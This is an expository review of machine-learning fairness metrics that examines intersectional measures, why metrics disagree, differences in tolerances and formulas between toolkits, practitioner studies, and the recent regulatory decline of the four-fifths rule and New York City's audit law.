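*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) introduces the worst-case ratio, which is calculated by applying an existing metric to every combination of protected attributes and dividing the lowest value by the highest. With two groups and selection rates, this gives the familiar ratio of 0.64.

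Kearns and colleagues measure subgroup fairness by taking the gap between each group's selection rate and the overall rate, multiplying it by the group's share of the population, and reporting the largest result. In the hiring model this is |0.50 − 0.41| × 0.5 = 0.045.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, introduced differential fairness. It is the smallest number ε for which every pair of groups, sᵢ and sⱼ, and every outcome, y, satisfy:

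e^−ε ≤ P(M = y | sᵢ) / P(M = y | sⱼ) ≤ e^ε

In the hiring model, ε must be at least ln(0.50/0.32), or about 0.45, for interviews and at least ln(0.68/0.50), or about 0.31, for rejections. The larger value applies, so differential fairness here is the logarithm of the usual selection ratio. The four-fifths rule would correspond to an ε of about 0.22.

Counting rejections as well as selections can change the result. If a model selected 95% of one group and 80% of another, the selection ratio of 0.84 would pass the four-fifths rule. But the second group's rejection rate would be four times as high, which gives an ε of 1.39.

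Differential fairness is also closely related to individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues had already suggested the same logarithm as one way to measure how far apart two people's chances are. If their condition is applied to groups instead of people, with the distance between every two groups set to ε, it becomes differential fairness.

A useful property of differential fairness is that a limit on ε for the combinations also applies to each attribute separately. A large group's rate is an average of the rates of the smaller groups within it, so it cannot be more extreme than all of them. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with invented university admissions:

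| | Gender A admitted | Gender B admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 93% | 87% |
| Race 2 | 73% | 69% |
| Overall | 78% | 83% |

Gender A has a higher admission rate within each race but a lower one overall, because most applicants of gender A belong to race 2, which has lower admission rates. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The disparity measure ε is 0.23 for gender, 0.87 for race and 1.51 for the combinations. An auditor who checked only gender would underestimate the disparity and get its direction wrong within each race.

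### How much the intersectional measures differ

Intersectional measures can give conflicting results in the same way as ordinary group measures. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) extended differential fairness to true and false positive rates. The hiring model meets equalised odds, so its ε for these rates is 0, a perfect result, but its ε for selection rates is 0.45.

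Ghosh and colleagues tested their ratio on a model that predicts which US law students will pass the bar exam. A false negative is a student who passes although the model predicted failure.

| False negative rate | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Men | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.027 | 0.015 |

The overall rate is 0.006 for women and 0.017 for men, so the model seems to favour women, but the rate is higher for Black women than for white men. Ghosh and colleagues call this a reversal of the trend, which is misleading because women have a lower rate than men of the same race in all four columns. The combined table does show that Black students of both sexes fare worst, which an auditor who looked only at gender would miss.

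They conclude that the model is far from fair because the lowest rate divided by the highest is 0.04. But the corresponding true positive rates range from 0.935 to 0.998, a ratio of 0.94. Both ratios describe the same predictions, so whether the model appears fair depends on the base measure, as it does with two groups.

According to Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, existing intersectional notions all depend on how unfairly the worst-off group fares, and differ only in how they identify and limit the groups they examine. This is largely true of the worst-case ratio, subgroup fairness and differential fairness. But their own survey contains exceptions:

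- **Multicalibration** requires scores to be accurate in each of many overlapping groups, so it has a different base measure.
- **Probabilistic fairness** allows unfairness above a chosen level for a small share of the population, so it does not depend on the worst-off group alone.
- **Approximate metric fairness** starts from individual fairness. It requires the distance condition to hold for nearly all pairs of people, which indirectly protects every sufficiently large group.

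### When the groups become very small

Combining attributes quickly produces more groups than most datasets can support. With p attributes that each have K values, there are K^p full combinations. Including broader groups, such as all women or all older women, raises the total to (K + 1)^p − 1. The table assumes two values for each attribute and 10,000 people.

| Attributes | Full combinations | All groups, including broader ones | Average number of people in a full combination |
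|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 26 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 32 | 242 | about 310 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,048 | about 10 |

Suppose each of the 1,024 combinations in the last row contains ten people, and a model selects each person at random with probability 0.4. On average, the model would select nobody from about six of the combinations. Differential fairness would then be infinite, even though the model treated everyone alike.

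Foulds and colleagues add a small number, α, to the counts so that ε stays finite when nobody in a group is selected, but the value of ε then depends heavily on α. With α = 1, a group with nobody selected out of ten has an estimated rate of (0 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.083, and comparing it with a large group whose rate is 0.40 gives an ε of 1.6. With α = 0.1, ε is 3.7. Morina and colleagues found that such single estimates can be unstable, and propose methods that also show how uncertain the result is. Their example dataset has 32,000 people from the 1994 US census, but only hundreds from the smallest racial groups.

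Kearns and colleagues' measure, subgroup fairness, weights each group's gap by the group's size. Foulds and colleagues object that this gives minorities the least protection. Suppose a model selects 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the groups are equally large, subgroup fairness is 0.175. If the minority makes up 1% of the population, it is 0.007, which looks almost fair, although the model still selects only 10% of the minority. Differential fairness, the measure Foulds and colleagues propose, is 2.08 in both cases.

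The weighting has a statistical purpose, because estimates are more reliable for larger groups. Kearns and colleagues also note that no imperfect model could be fair to every possible group, since a critic could always define a group as "the people the model got wrong". They therefore consider only groups defined by simple rules about protected attributes. In one test, they trained models to roughly equalise false positive rates across a very large number of such groups, built from 18 attributes, and the models still made useful predictions. But if a small group matters morally, its size is a better reason to collect more data about it than to give its members less weight.

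Models can also appear especially unfair to people in combined groups by chance. Souligne and Subbian (2026) tested two medical models in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, one for bleeding linked to a common type of antidepressant and one for stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. Disparities were larger for combinations of race and gender than for either attribute alone, but most were similar to those expected if group membership were random.

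The first finding is less informative than it sounds, because the largest gap in a rate can never shrink when an auditor divides groups further. The rate for a large group is an average of the rates for its parts. To show that a combined group suffers a special disadvantage, researchers need to compare the gap with what chance would produce, as in this study. Even then, a result consistent with chance does not show that a model is free of such disadvantage, since a real one in a small group may be too hard to detect.

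In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) study models that predict deaths in intensive care. They find that whether a model is judged fair can depend strongly on both the metrics used and how finely researchers divide the patients, and they advise checking how reliable the estimates for small groups are.

### What "intersectional" adds

In practice, intersectional audits often apply ordinary metrics to finer groups. The toolkit *FairLogue* (2026) computes measures of statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds first for single attributes and then for combinations of them. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) applies subgroup fairness and differential fairness to chatbots' answers to multiple-choice questions.

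Foulds and colleagues argue that intersectionality means more than this. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in the 1980s and argued that racism and sexism together can harm Black women in ways that neither explains alone. Foulds and colleagues list five criteria for an intersectional definition of fairness. Four concern which groups the definition should protect, including small minorities. The fifth is that it should correct differences that result from structural disadvantage rather than accept them as differences in merit.

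They give the example of a model that predicts students' grades for college admissions. Poverty, discrimination and poor access to health care can all lower a student's grades, so an accurate model may repeat the effects of unfair treatment. They therefore prefer to compare admission rates rather than error rates, which are calculated by treating the recorded grades as correct.

This is a good reason for choosing a base measure, but it does not require a new type of metric. The same argument supports statistical parity between women and men, which involves no combinations of attributes, and it matches the second row of Binns's table. For people who reject the argument, Foulds and colleagues also offer a measure called bias amplification, which is the model's ε minus the ε of the original records. In the hiring example, 50% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified, so the records have an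 ε of ln(0.50/0.20) = 0.92. The model's ε is 0.45, so its bias amplification is −0.47. On this measure the model is better than fair, because its decisions are less unequal than the records.

Structural disadvantage matters for the choice of groups. An auditor who relies on statistics alone tends to drop combinations with few people, whatever their history. Gohar and Cheng warn that limiting the groups for computational convenience can become a form of gerrymandering, and want more of the people affected to take part in the decision. A history of discrimination is a reason to examine a small group anyway, perhaps through interviews or a larger sample.

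Some researchers use the word "intersectional" for metrics that don't combine attributes. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) has eight metrics and uses the label for those that do not accept existing differences in merit between groups. One of its individual metrics adds a constant to the disadvantaged group's qualifications and then compares similar people. An auditor could calculate that metric for the hiring model using only groups A and B, but would need a second attribute, such as age, to look for the kind of gerrymandering that Kearns and colleagues describe.

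## Whether different metrics give different verdicts

The hiring model from the first section meets equalised odds and fails statistical parity, but that example is invented, so it cannot show how often metrics disagree on real data. Majumder and colleagues reviewed 60 recent papers and found that only 13 used more than five fairness metrics. Leaving out the rest does little harm if the metrics mostly agree, but otherwise a researcher's verdict may depend on which few they picked.

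### Thirty metrics on seven datasets

In 2021, Majumder and colleagues ran 30 metrics from the AIF360 toolkit on seven datasets. The smallest covered 297 heart patients and the largest 48,842 people from the US census. COMPAS and the German credit data were also among them. They trained three kinds of model on each dataset:

- an ordinary logistic regression
- a logistic regression after "reweighing", which gives some training examples more weight to even out the groups
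- a "meta fair classifier", which includes a penalty for unfairness in its training

They repeated this 25 times with different random splits of the data, then calculated the rank correlation between every pair of metrics and grouped the metrics that rose and fell together. For the verdicts, they used AIF360's tolerances, under which a result is fair if it falls between −0.1 and 0.1 for a metric with an ideal value of 0, or between 0.8 and 1.2 for a metric with an ideal value of 1.

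The share of metrics on which a dataset was unfair ranged from 23% to 100%, with a median of 62%. At 62%, two metrics picked at random would give different verdicts about 47% of the time. The 100% figure comes from the four metrics applied to a dataset without a model. For the 26 metrics applied to a model's decisions, the range was 23% to 77%.

Those 26 metrics formed seven clusters:

| Metrics in the cluster | Number |
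|---|---|
| Gaps and ratios in selection rates, true positive, false positive and false negative rates; average odds difference | 8 |
| Inequality between groups (entropy, Theil and related indices) | 6 |
| Gaps and ratios in the false omission rate and the overall error rate | 4 |
| Inequality between individuals (the same kinds of index) | 3 |
| Gap and ratio in the false discovery rate | 2 |
| Average absolute odds difference; bias amplification | 2 |
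| Overall selection rate | 1 |

The four dataset metrics formed three more clusters. Majumder and colleagues advise developers to decide which kind of fairness matters, find the cluster for that kind, and test one metric from that cluster.

Metrics did not have to be very similar to share a cluster. In the journal version, Majumder and colleagues define the dissimilarity of two metrics as 1 minus the size of their correlation, and stop merging clusters at a dissimilarity of 0.57. If this is an average over pairs, as they describe it, two sets of metrics could merge with an average correlation of only about 0.43. The exact cut-off matters little, though, because any value between 0.49 and 0.64 gives the same seven clusters.

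### How much disagreement comes from the pass mark

Some of the conflicting verdicts say little about fairness. These are results from the 2021 version for the German credit data, all judged with a tolerance of 0.1:

| Metric | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy index | 0.076 | Fair |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.553 | Unfair |
| Between-group indices | About 0.002 | Fair |
| Gap in true positive rates | −0.077 | Fair |
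| Gap in false negative rates | 0.077 | Unfair |

The coefficient of variation here is twice the square root of the entropy index, so the two contain the same information. They get different verdicts because the same tolerance of 0.1 applies to both, even though their scales differ. The coefficient exceeds 0.1 once the entropy index exceeds 0.0025, which makes its test 40 times stricter.

AIF360's older documentation gives the coefficient as two times the square root of the index. The current documentation gives it as the square root of two times the index, which matches the usual statistical definition. An index of 0.076 now gives a coefficient of 0.39 instead of 0.55, and someone comparing an old audit with a new one could mistake the drop for an improvement.

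The between-group indices have the opposite problem, because they rarely leave the "fair" range. With two groups of equal size, the between-group entropy index reaches 0.1 only when the groups' average benefits differ by 89% of the overall average. A model could produce that gap by selecting a share of one group 45 percentage points above the share that is qualified, and a share of the other 45 points below, though a far smaller gap would worry most people.

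The last two rows of the table must contain a mistake, because the two gaps in them are always the same size and should get the same verdict under the same tolerance.

The 2023 journal version used 100 repetitions but did not resolve these problems. Its table gives a range of 27% to 73% for the 26 metrics, while its text keeps the older figures. On the German data, Majumder and colleagues mark four metrics as unfair even though their median values are within the tolerance for all three models: the entropy index, the Theil index, the gap in false negative rates and the ratio of selection rates. Correcting these four would reduce the share of metrics marked unfair on this dataset from 50% to 35%.

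Ten of the 26 metrics also give the same verdict on all seven datasets in that table. Five of them, all between-group indices, always pass. The other five always fail, including the overall selection rate, which Majumder and colleagues compare with an ideal value of 0. Excluding these ten increases agreement on some datasets. The share of metrics indicating unfairness falls from 27% to 13% for the student data and rises from 73% to 88% for the Titanic data, but the remaining metrics still split evenly on the German and bank data. Majumder and colleagues left the effect of changing the tolerances to future work.

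Similar problems affect ordinary metrics in other software. Esri's *How fairness works*, a guide to the company's mapping software, gives acceptable ranges of up to 0.25 for differences and at least 0.8 for ratios. Esri calls these ranges "somewhat arbitrary". In the guide's example, a model selects about 19% of men. If it selected no women, the difference would be about 0.19 and would pass, but the ratio would be 0 and would fail. The tolerance can affect which model is chosen, because the software picks the one with the lowest prediction error among those that pass.

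Holistic AI's *Metrics*, the documentation for another toolkit, lists ±0.1 as the "fair area" for many metrics that use different scales. One of them, the "2SD-Rule", measures the gap in selection rates in standard deviations, and its name suggests a limit of 2. If the unit is the standard deviation of the gap, a model that selected two groups at the same underlying rate would fall within ±0.1 in only about 8% of large samples.

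### One name, several formulas

Metrics that seem to be the same can also disagree because software calculates them differently. Equalised odds involves two gaps, one in true positive rates (TPR) and one in false positive rates (FPR), and there are several ways to combine them:

| Calculation | TPR gap +0.10, FPR gap −0.10 | TPR gap +0.14, FPR gap +0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, keeping the signs | 0 | 0.09 |
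| Average, ignoring the signs | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Largest gap, ignoring the signs | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the first model passes under all three calculations, although only one of them gives a gap of zero. The second model passes under either average but fails under the largest gap.

AIF360 offers all three under separate names. Its documentation says of the signed average that "a value of 0 indicates equality of odds", but the first model is a counterexample. Fairlearn has one function, the equalised odds difference, which returns the largest gap by default and the average of the absolute gaps if the user changes a setting. Two people could therefore correctly report different values for the "equalised odds difference" of the same model. In the programming language R, yardstick's *Equalized odds* function also returns the largest gap.

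In *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, Fairlearn's developers discussed whether to add an "average odds difference", which a contributor had proposed partly because AIF360 had one. Another developer noticed that opposite gaps cancel out in AIF360's version but not in the proposed one, so the same name would have covered two formulas. The developers instead added the average as an option to the existing function. One of them still advised calculating the two error rates separately, as Matos and colleagues also recommend.

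IBM's *Average odds difference metric*, a page about the company's monitoring software, describes the metric in terms of false positives and false negatives instead, which can change what an average means. The first model has a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate for one group, so it makes fewer errors of both kinds for that group. A signed average of the false positive and false negative gaps would be −0.10, reflecting this advantage. AIF360's signed average mainly measures whether a model is more lenient towards one group. It is 0 here because this model is not more lenient towards either group.

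### Disagreement that no pass mark explains

Repairing a model is a better test of real disagreement, because whether a metric moves towards or away from its ideal value doesn't depend on the tolerance. When Majumder and colleagues applied reweighing, 11 to 19 of the 26 metrics improved and 5 to 15 got worse, depending on the dataset. The table shows the median gaps between groups for two of the datasets.

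| Gap between groups | COMPAS, before | COMPAS, after | German credit, before | German credit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | −0.281 | −0.049 | −0.159 | 0 |
| True positive rate | −0.263 | −0.004 | −0.077 | 0 |
| False positive rate | −0.136 | −0.018 | −0.303 | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 0.044 | 0.138 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| False omission rate | −0.077 | −0.133 | 0 | −0.503 |

On COMPAS, reweighing almost removed the gaps in error rates but tripled the gap in false discovery rates, and therefore in precision. The impossibility theorems predict this kind of trade-off when base rates differ. An auditor who cares about error rates would conclude that reweighing made the model fairer, while one who cares about precision would conclude the opposite, whatever tolerance they chose.

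In the German results, three gaps disappear while the gap in false omission rates reaches 0.5, which looks even more contradictory. However, the reweighed model gave about 95% of people a good credit rating, which makes it easy to treat the groups alike. The false omission rate depends only on the people a model rejects, and this model rejected about 9 of the 200 in a typical test set. One or two decisions could change the gap a lot, so the 0.5 gap is weak evidence that the repair harmed anyone.

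### An index of disagreement

In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) proposes the Fairness Disagreement Index to measure how much metrics disagree. The index first rescales each metric to run from 0 to 1 across the groups. For each pair of metrics, it then averages how far apart the rescaled values are and how many places apart the two metrics rank each group. The index is the mean over all pairs, and 0 means perfect agreement.

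Alsayed tested the metrics on face verification, in which a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. The test used two models, FaceNet and ArcFace, and the public collection Labeled Faces in the Wild. As the cut-off for a match rose from 0.20 to 0.28, the index for FaceNet fell from 1.14 to 1.10. For ArcFace it ranged from 1.05 to 0.99. Alsayed concludes that the metrics disagree substantially and that this is a "fundamental property" of using several metrics.

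The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names. This is enough to test how an index behaves but cannot show how often metrics disagree about race or sex. The group results also don't support the conclusion:

| Initial | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| G–L | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
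| M–R | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| S–Z | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

All three measures rank the groups in the same order, from best served to worst, but the published formula gives an index of 0.91 for this table. High accuracy is good and high error rates are bad, and the formula does not reverse either one, so it treats perfect agreement as a reversed ranking. Replacing accuracy with the overall error rate reduces the index to 0.02. The same fault could explain much of the reported disagreement, but this does not prove that it explains all of it, because the table and the reported index values may come from different cut-offs.

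The figures also cannot all be right. Accuracy is a weighted average of the shares of matching and non-matching pairs that a model judges correctly. For the first group those shares are 0.97 and 0.95, so its accuracy must lie between them, but the reported figure is 0.90. The other three rows have the same problem. The study is therefore poor evidence of how much metrics disagree, though a corrected index might be useful.

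### Testing the measures themselves

Researchers who study recommender systems, which suggest things such as films, news or jobs, have checked more thoroughly how fairness measures behave. Rampisela argues in a thesis that researchers often propose measures without showing which recommendations would get the best or worst score, how scores are distributed in practice, or whether the formula ever divides by zero. Rampisela analyses measures mathematically, then runs experiments on data to test how closely they correlate, what scores a system can actually achieve, and how the scores change when someone artificially inserts items into the recommendations.

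Many of these measures concern the items, because a seller or musician benefits when a system recommends their work. Small examples illustrate two of the limitations that Rampisela names. The first is "quantity-insensitivity". Suppose a system makes eight recommendations from a catalogue of four songs. It could recommend each song twice, or one song five times and the others once each. The share of songs recommended at least once is 100% in both cases, so a measure based only on that share can't distinguish them. The Gini index, which measures inequality, is 0 in the first case and 0.375 in the second.

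The other is "non-realisability", meaning that a system cannot reach a measure's theoretical best or worst score. If a system recommends three different songs to one user from a catalogue of ten, seven songs are left out, so the Gini index cannot be lower than 0.7. Someone who knows only that 0 is ideal would think the system very unfair, although no list of three songs could do better. Knowing the achievable range would also help with AIF360's between-group indices, where a tolerance of 0.1 covers almost every result that a real model is likely to produce.

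### Disagreement by chance

Metrics can also disagree because of who happens to be in the sample. Suppose the hiring model's error rates are equal in both groups, and an auditor tests it on 200 new applicants with the same mix of qualified and unqualified people in each group as before. The gap in true positive rates would exceed a tolerance of 0.1 in about 32% of such samples, and the gap in false positive rates would exceed it in about 16%. The two metrics would therefore give different verdicts in nearly 40% of audits, even though the model satisfies both conditions exactly.

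To keep the measured gap in true positive rates within 0.1 in 95% of samples, the auditor would need about 123 qualified applicants from each group. Only 20% of group B is qualified, so the auditor would need about 615 applicants from that group. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 would quadruple these numbers. In the experiment by Majumder and colleagues, each test set for the heart data contained only about 60 patients of all ages, so some of the verdicts probably depended on chance.

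Testing more groups or metrics makes false alarms more likely. If each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a gap, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of showing at least one false gap. Fairlearn warns about this "multiple comparisons problem" and recommends statistical corrections. Fairness metrics calculated from the same people are not independent, so the true figure will usually differ. Even so, an auditor who runs 30 metrics and reports only the worst result will exaggerate the unfairness.

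### When correlation justifies dropping a metric

An auditor can safely drop a metric when another one determines it exactly, as the gap in true positive rates determines the gap in false negative rates. If the two metrics have different scales, the auditor also needs to convert the pass threshold. For example, a tolerance of 0.1 on the coefficient of variation is not equivalent to a tolerance of 0.1 on the entropy index.

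Correlation in observed data is weaker evidence than algebra that two metrics are interchangeable. Majumder and colleagues prefer correlation because metrics with very different formulas can behave alike. Their largest cluster contains both the gap in selection rates and the gap in true positive rates, so under their advice a developer could test only one. That developer could miss a change like the one in the hiring table, where group A's results stay the same while the model gets worse at recognising qualified people in group B.

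| True positive rate in group B | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The rank correlation between the gaps is 1, because every qualified person the model misses also lowers group B's selection rate. But with a tolerance of 0.1, the gap in selection rates fails every time, while the gap in true positive rates passes twice. Rank correlation measures whether two metrics move together, not how far each is from its ideal value. The two metrics also disagree on a real dataset, the German credit data, where the gap in selection rates is −0.159, which fails, and the gap in true positive rates is −0.077, which passes.

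A correlation may also hold in only one population. In the hiring example, the gap in selection rates starts at 0.18 because the groups contain different shares of qualified people. If those shares changed, the relationship between the two gaps would change too. The experiment's random splits all came from the same seven datasets, and its ordinary models were all logistic regressions, so its clusters might not apply to a new bank or a different kind of model.

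Low variability is not a good reason to drop a metric either. Majumder and colleagues call the between-group indices "insensitive" because their values changed little from one split to the next, but the values themselves are tiny. On COMPAS, the middle half of the results for the between-group entropy index spanned 0.002, about two thirds of the median of 0.003. For the gap in selection rates, the corresponding range was only about a fifth of the median.

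Correlated metrics can reasonably replace one another when a developer is monitoring the same model on similar people to see whether its fairness is improving or worsening. The developer should still recheck the correlation after retraining the model or using it somewhere new. Judging whether a model is fair should involve both metrics if they measure different conditions, however closely they correlate.

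Testing one metric per cluster also saves little work. Where the metrics within a cluster disagree, Majumder and colleagues suggest choosing one that gives a "fair" result and one that gives an "unfair" result, but a developer has to calculate them all to find out whether they disagree. This takes little effort once the decisions and true outcomes are available. It makes more sense to calculate many metrics and shorten the report people read, leaving out exact duplicates and keeping any result that would change the decision.

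## Whether shared definitions change practice

People may fail to measure fairness, or measure it badly, for reasons that shared definitions would not fix. A developer may have no record of users' ethnicity, a client who cares only about the launch date, or no legal duty to check. The case for a standard rests on the assumption that confusion over definitions is the obstacle.

### What developers do

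For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who work on AI systems. They recruited through personal contacts and an open call on LinkedIn, and did not mention fairness in their messages, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it.

Three participants used explicit fairness metrics, such as statistical parity or equalised odds. Eleven used ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy or the F1 score, as a proxy for fairness. Twelve had little or no evaluation of fairness. At least two people belong to two of these groups, so it is a coincidence that the numbers add up to 26.

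Accuracy is a poor substitute for a fairness metric. One participant said of a COVID-19 dataset that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". By that standard, a model that is right about 90% of 900 people in one group and 50% of 100 people in another would be fair, because its overall accuracy is 86%.

The interviews also covered what gets in the way. Some people gave more than one answer, and others gave none that fitted a category.

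| Topic | Number of participants, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Difficulties in applying fairness | Data 12, unclear definitions or metrics 4, the model 3, time 1 |
| Difficulties in checking fairness | Data 10, the model 4, context or organisation 4, evaluation systems 3, unclear definitions 2 |
| Fairness against performance, usability and deadlines | Left out of the decision 16, negotiable 6, a core value 4 |
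| Fairness against product features | Features first 16, fairness first or equal 5, fairness neglected 3, depends on the feature 2 |

Unclear definitions rank well below data in this table, but the interviews probably understate the problem, because a participant who believes that an accurate model is a fair one does not find the definition unclear. Another participant had never heard of fairness in this sense before the interview.

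Specialists also confuse fairness terms. Boufaied and colleagues write in their background section that a model is highly unlikely to achieve both demographic parity and statistical parity, but these are two names for the same condition, as they recognise in their introduction. They would have caught the mistake by checking a shared glossary.

A lack of definitions is a weaker explanation for why the 16 people left fairness out of their decisions. One of them, a senior data science manager, had used statistical parity, equalised odds, calibration by group and individual fairness, and so knew the metrics better than almost anyone else in the study. The manager still put deadlines first, and said fairness would lose priority unless someone made it an explicit product requirement. In this one case, knowing the definitions was not enough to make fairness a priority.

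### What researchers report

*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) examined 45 highly cited papers, 23 on heart disease and 22 on COVID-19. None of them evaluated fairness metrics. The review team had expected more from the COVID-19 papers because they were written after fairness metrics had become well known.

The figure of zero depends partly on what counts as a fairness metric. The review notes that it was "somewhat common" for papers to compare AUROCs between groups such as men and women. Matos and colleagues count such a difference as a fairness metric, so by their definition some of the 45 papers may have come close to reporting one without calling it that. But the papers rarely discussed what the differences meant for fairness, so counting these comparisons would not show that the researchers had considered fairness.

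Researchers who study fairness in medicine already largely agree on what to measure. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 272 papers on the subject, of which 248 (91%) used group fairness and only 17 (6%) used individual fairness. The most common notions were equal opportunity, equalised odds and statistical parity. Only nine papers assessed calibration, although doctors may undertreat a group whose risk scores are too low.

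The larger gap is between this specialist literature and the rest of medical AI. Liu and colleagues found one study on the fairness of AI in oral health, while an earlier review they cite found about 200 studies of AI in that field. All 272 papers used previously collected data, and work on fairness when hospitals put models into use was rare. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) describes a similar gap in software engineering. The 95 studies it selected were largely academic, with little industry involvement, and most of the proposed solutions were far from ready for commercial use.

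Putman, Lewis and Rudoler's *How is fairness measured in practice?* examines how researchers justify their choice of metric. It covers 312 papers, published between 2015 and March 2025, that tested or discussed the fairness of predictions on real data. The analysis found 144 metrics, even after merging those that had different names but the same calculation. Only 19 appeared in ten or more papers, and metrics based on the table of errors made up 80% of all uses.

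| Reason given for choosing a metric | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers had used it | 235 | 75% |
| A plausible argument, without evidence | 32 | 10% |
| Evidence that it is valid | 15 | 5% |
| The paper repeats an earlier study | 11 | 4% |

Most of these researchers were therefore already following a convention. An official standard would give them something better to cite, but they could still cite it without asking whether the metric suits their case. Only two of the 312 papers included the algorithm's users in the fairness analysis, and none included the people it makes predictions about.

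### How the four-fifths rule became a default

The four-fifths rule is an example of how a shared number can affect practice. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal bodies adopted in 1978. Federal agencies compare the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest rate, and generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact".

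The guidelines do not treat 0.8 as a strict pass mark. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on very few people. Two invented employers show why:

| | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,100 of 10,000 | 0.82 |

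The small employer fails, but interviewing one more woman would bring its ratio to 0.80. The large employer passes even though it interviewed 900 fewer women than men, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Showing adverse impact is also only the first step in a legal argument. The employer can reply that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the guidelines explain how to show this. A fitness test for firefighters might produce a ratio of selection rates well below 0.8 and still be lawful.

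Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that AI researchers took the four-fifths rule, one part of discrimination law, and treated it as the whole. In law, "disparate impact" refers to a practice that disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers gave that name to the rule's ratio, and developers then built the 0.8 threshold into popular software. Watkins and colleagues argue that the resulting metric carries a moral judgement that the original rule did not, because a model below the threshold now appears unfair, whereas an employer below it only had to explain the disparity.

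The criticism is sound. A lender or a hospital that copies the threshold uses a number designed to help US agencies decide which employers to look at more closely, without the rule's exceptions or the chance to justify a gap. Still, the rule changed practice by giving developers a default they could apply without studying the law, which is probably why it spread. A new standard could spread the same way and lose its qualifications just as easily.

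### The rule loses official support

The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the Justice Department, concluded on June 9, 2026 that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the removal took effect on July 31 and has limited practical impact on private employers.

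The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to withdraw its own version. The National Law Review reports that the agency projected in its agenda that final action would come in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. The agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

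None of this abolishes disparate impact liability, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. As Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face such claims. They would, however, lose an official description of how to measure adverse impact.

The changes to data collection may matter more. Under Title VII, the EEOC can issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. These reports cover people already employed, so selection rates can't be calculated from them alone. Constangy's *The Big Ten* lists a separate proposal to end the record-keeping requirements linked to the guidelines, which concern the effects of selection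 methods.

An employer that stops recording applicants' race cannot calculate the four-fifths ratio, equalised odds or any other comparison between racial groups. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that some state laws may still require employers to collect workforce data, and that the data can help either side in a discrimination case. An employer might therefore have more reason to keep collecting the data if it expects favourable figures.

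### Fixing the calculation or the report

New York City's Local Law 144 specifies a calculation more fully than most rules do. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools in the city have had to publish the results of a yearly independent audit. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

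The city chose the base measure, the comparison rule and the groups, but set no tolerance. The employer would have to report a ratio of 0.64 for the hiring model from the first section, but this law would not stop it from using the model.

The law has produced few public audits. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that a search of 391 employers' websites had found audit results from 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law applies only to tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Employers have much room to decide that their tools do neither, and a precise formula made little difference to those who could exempt themselves in this way.

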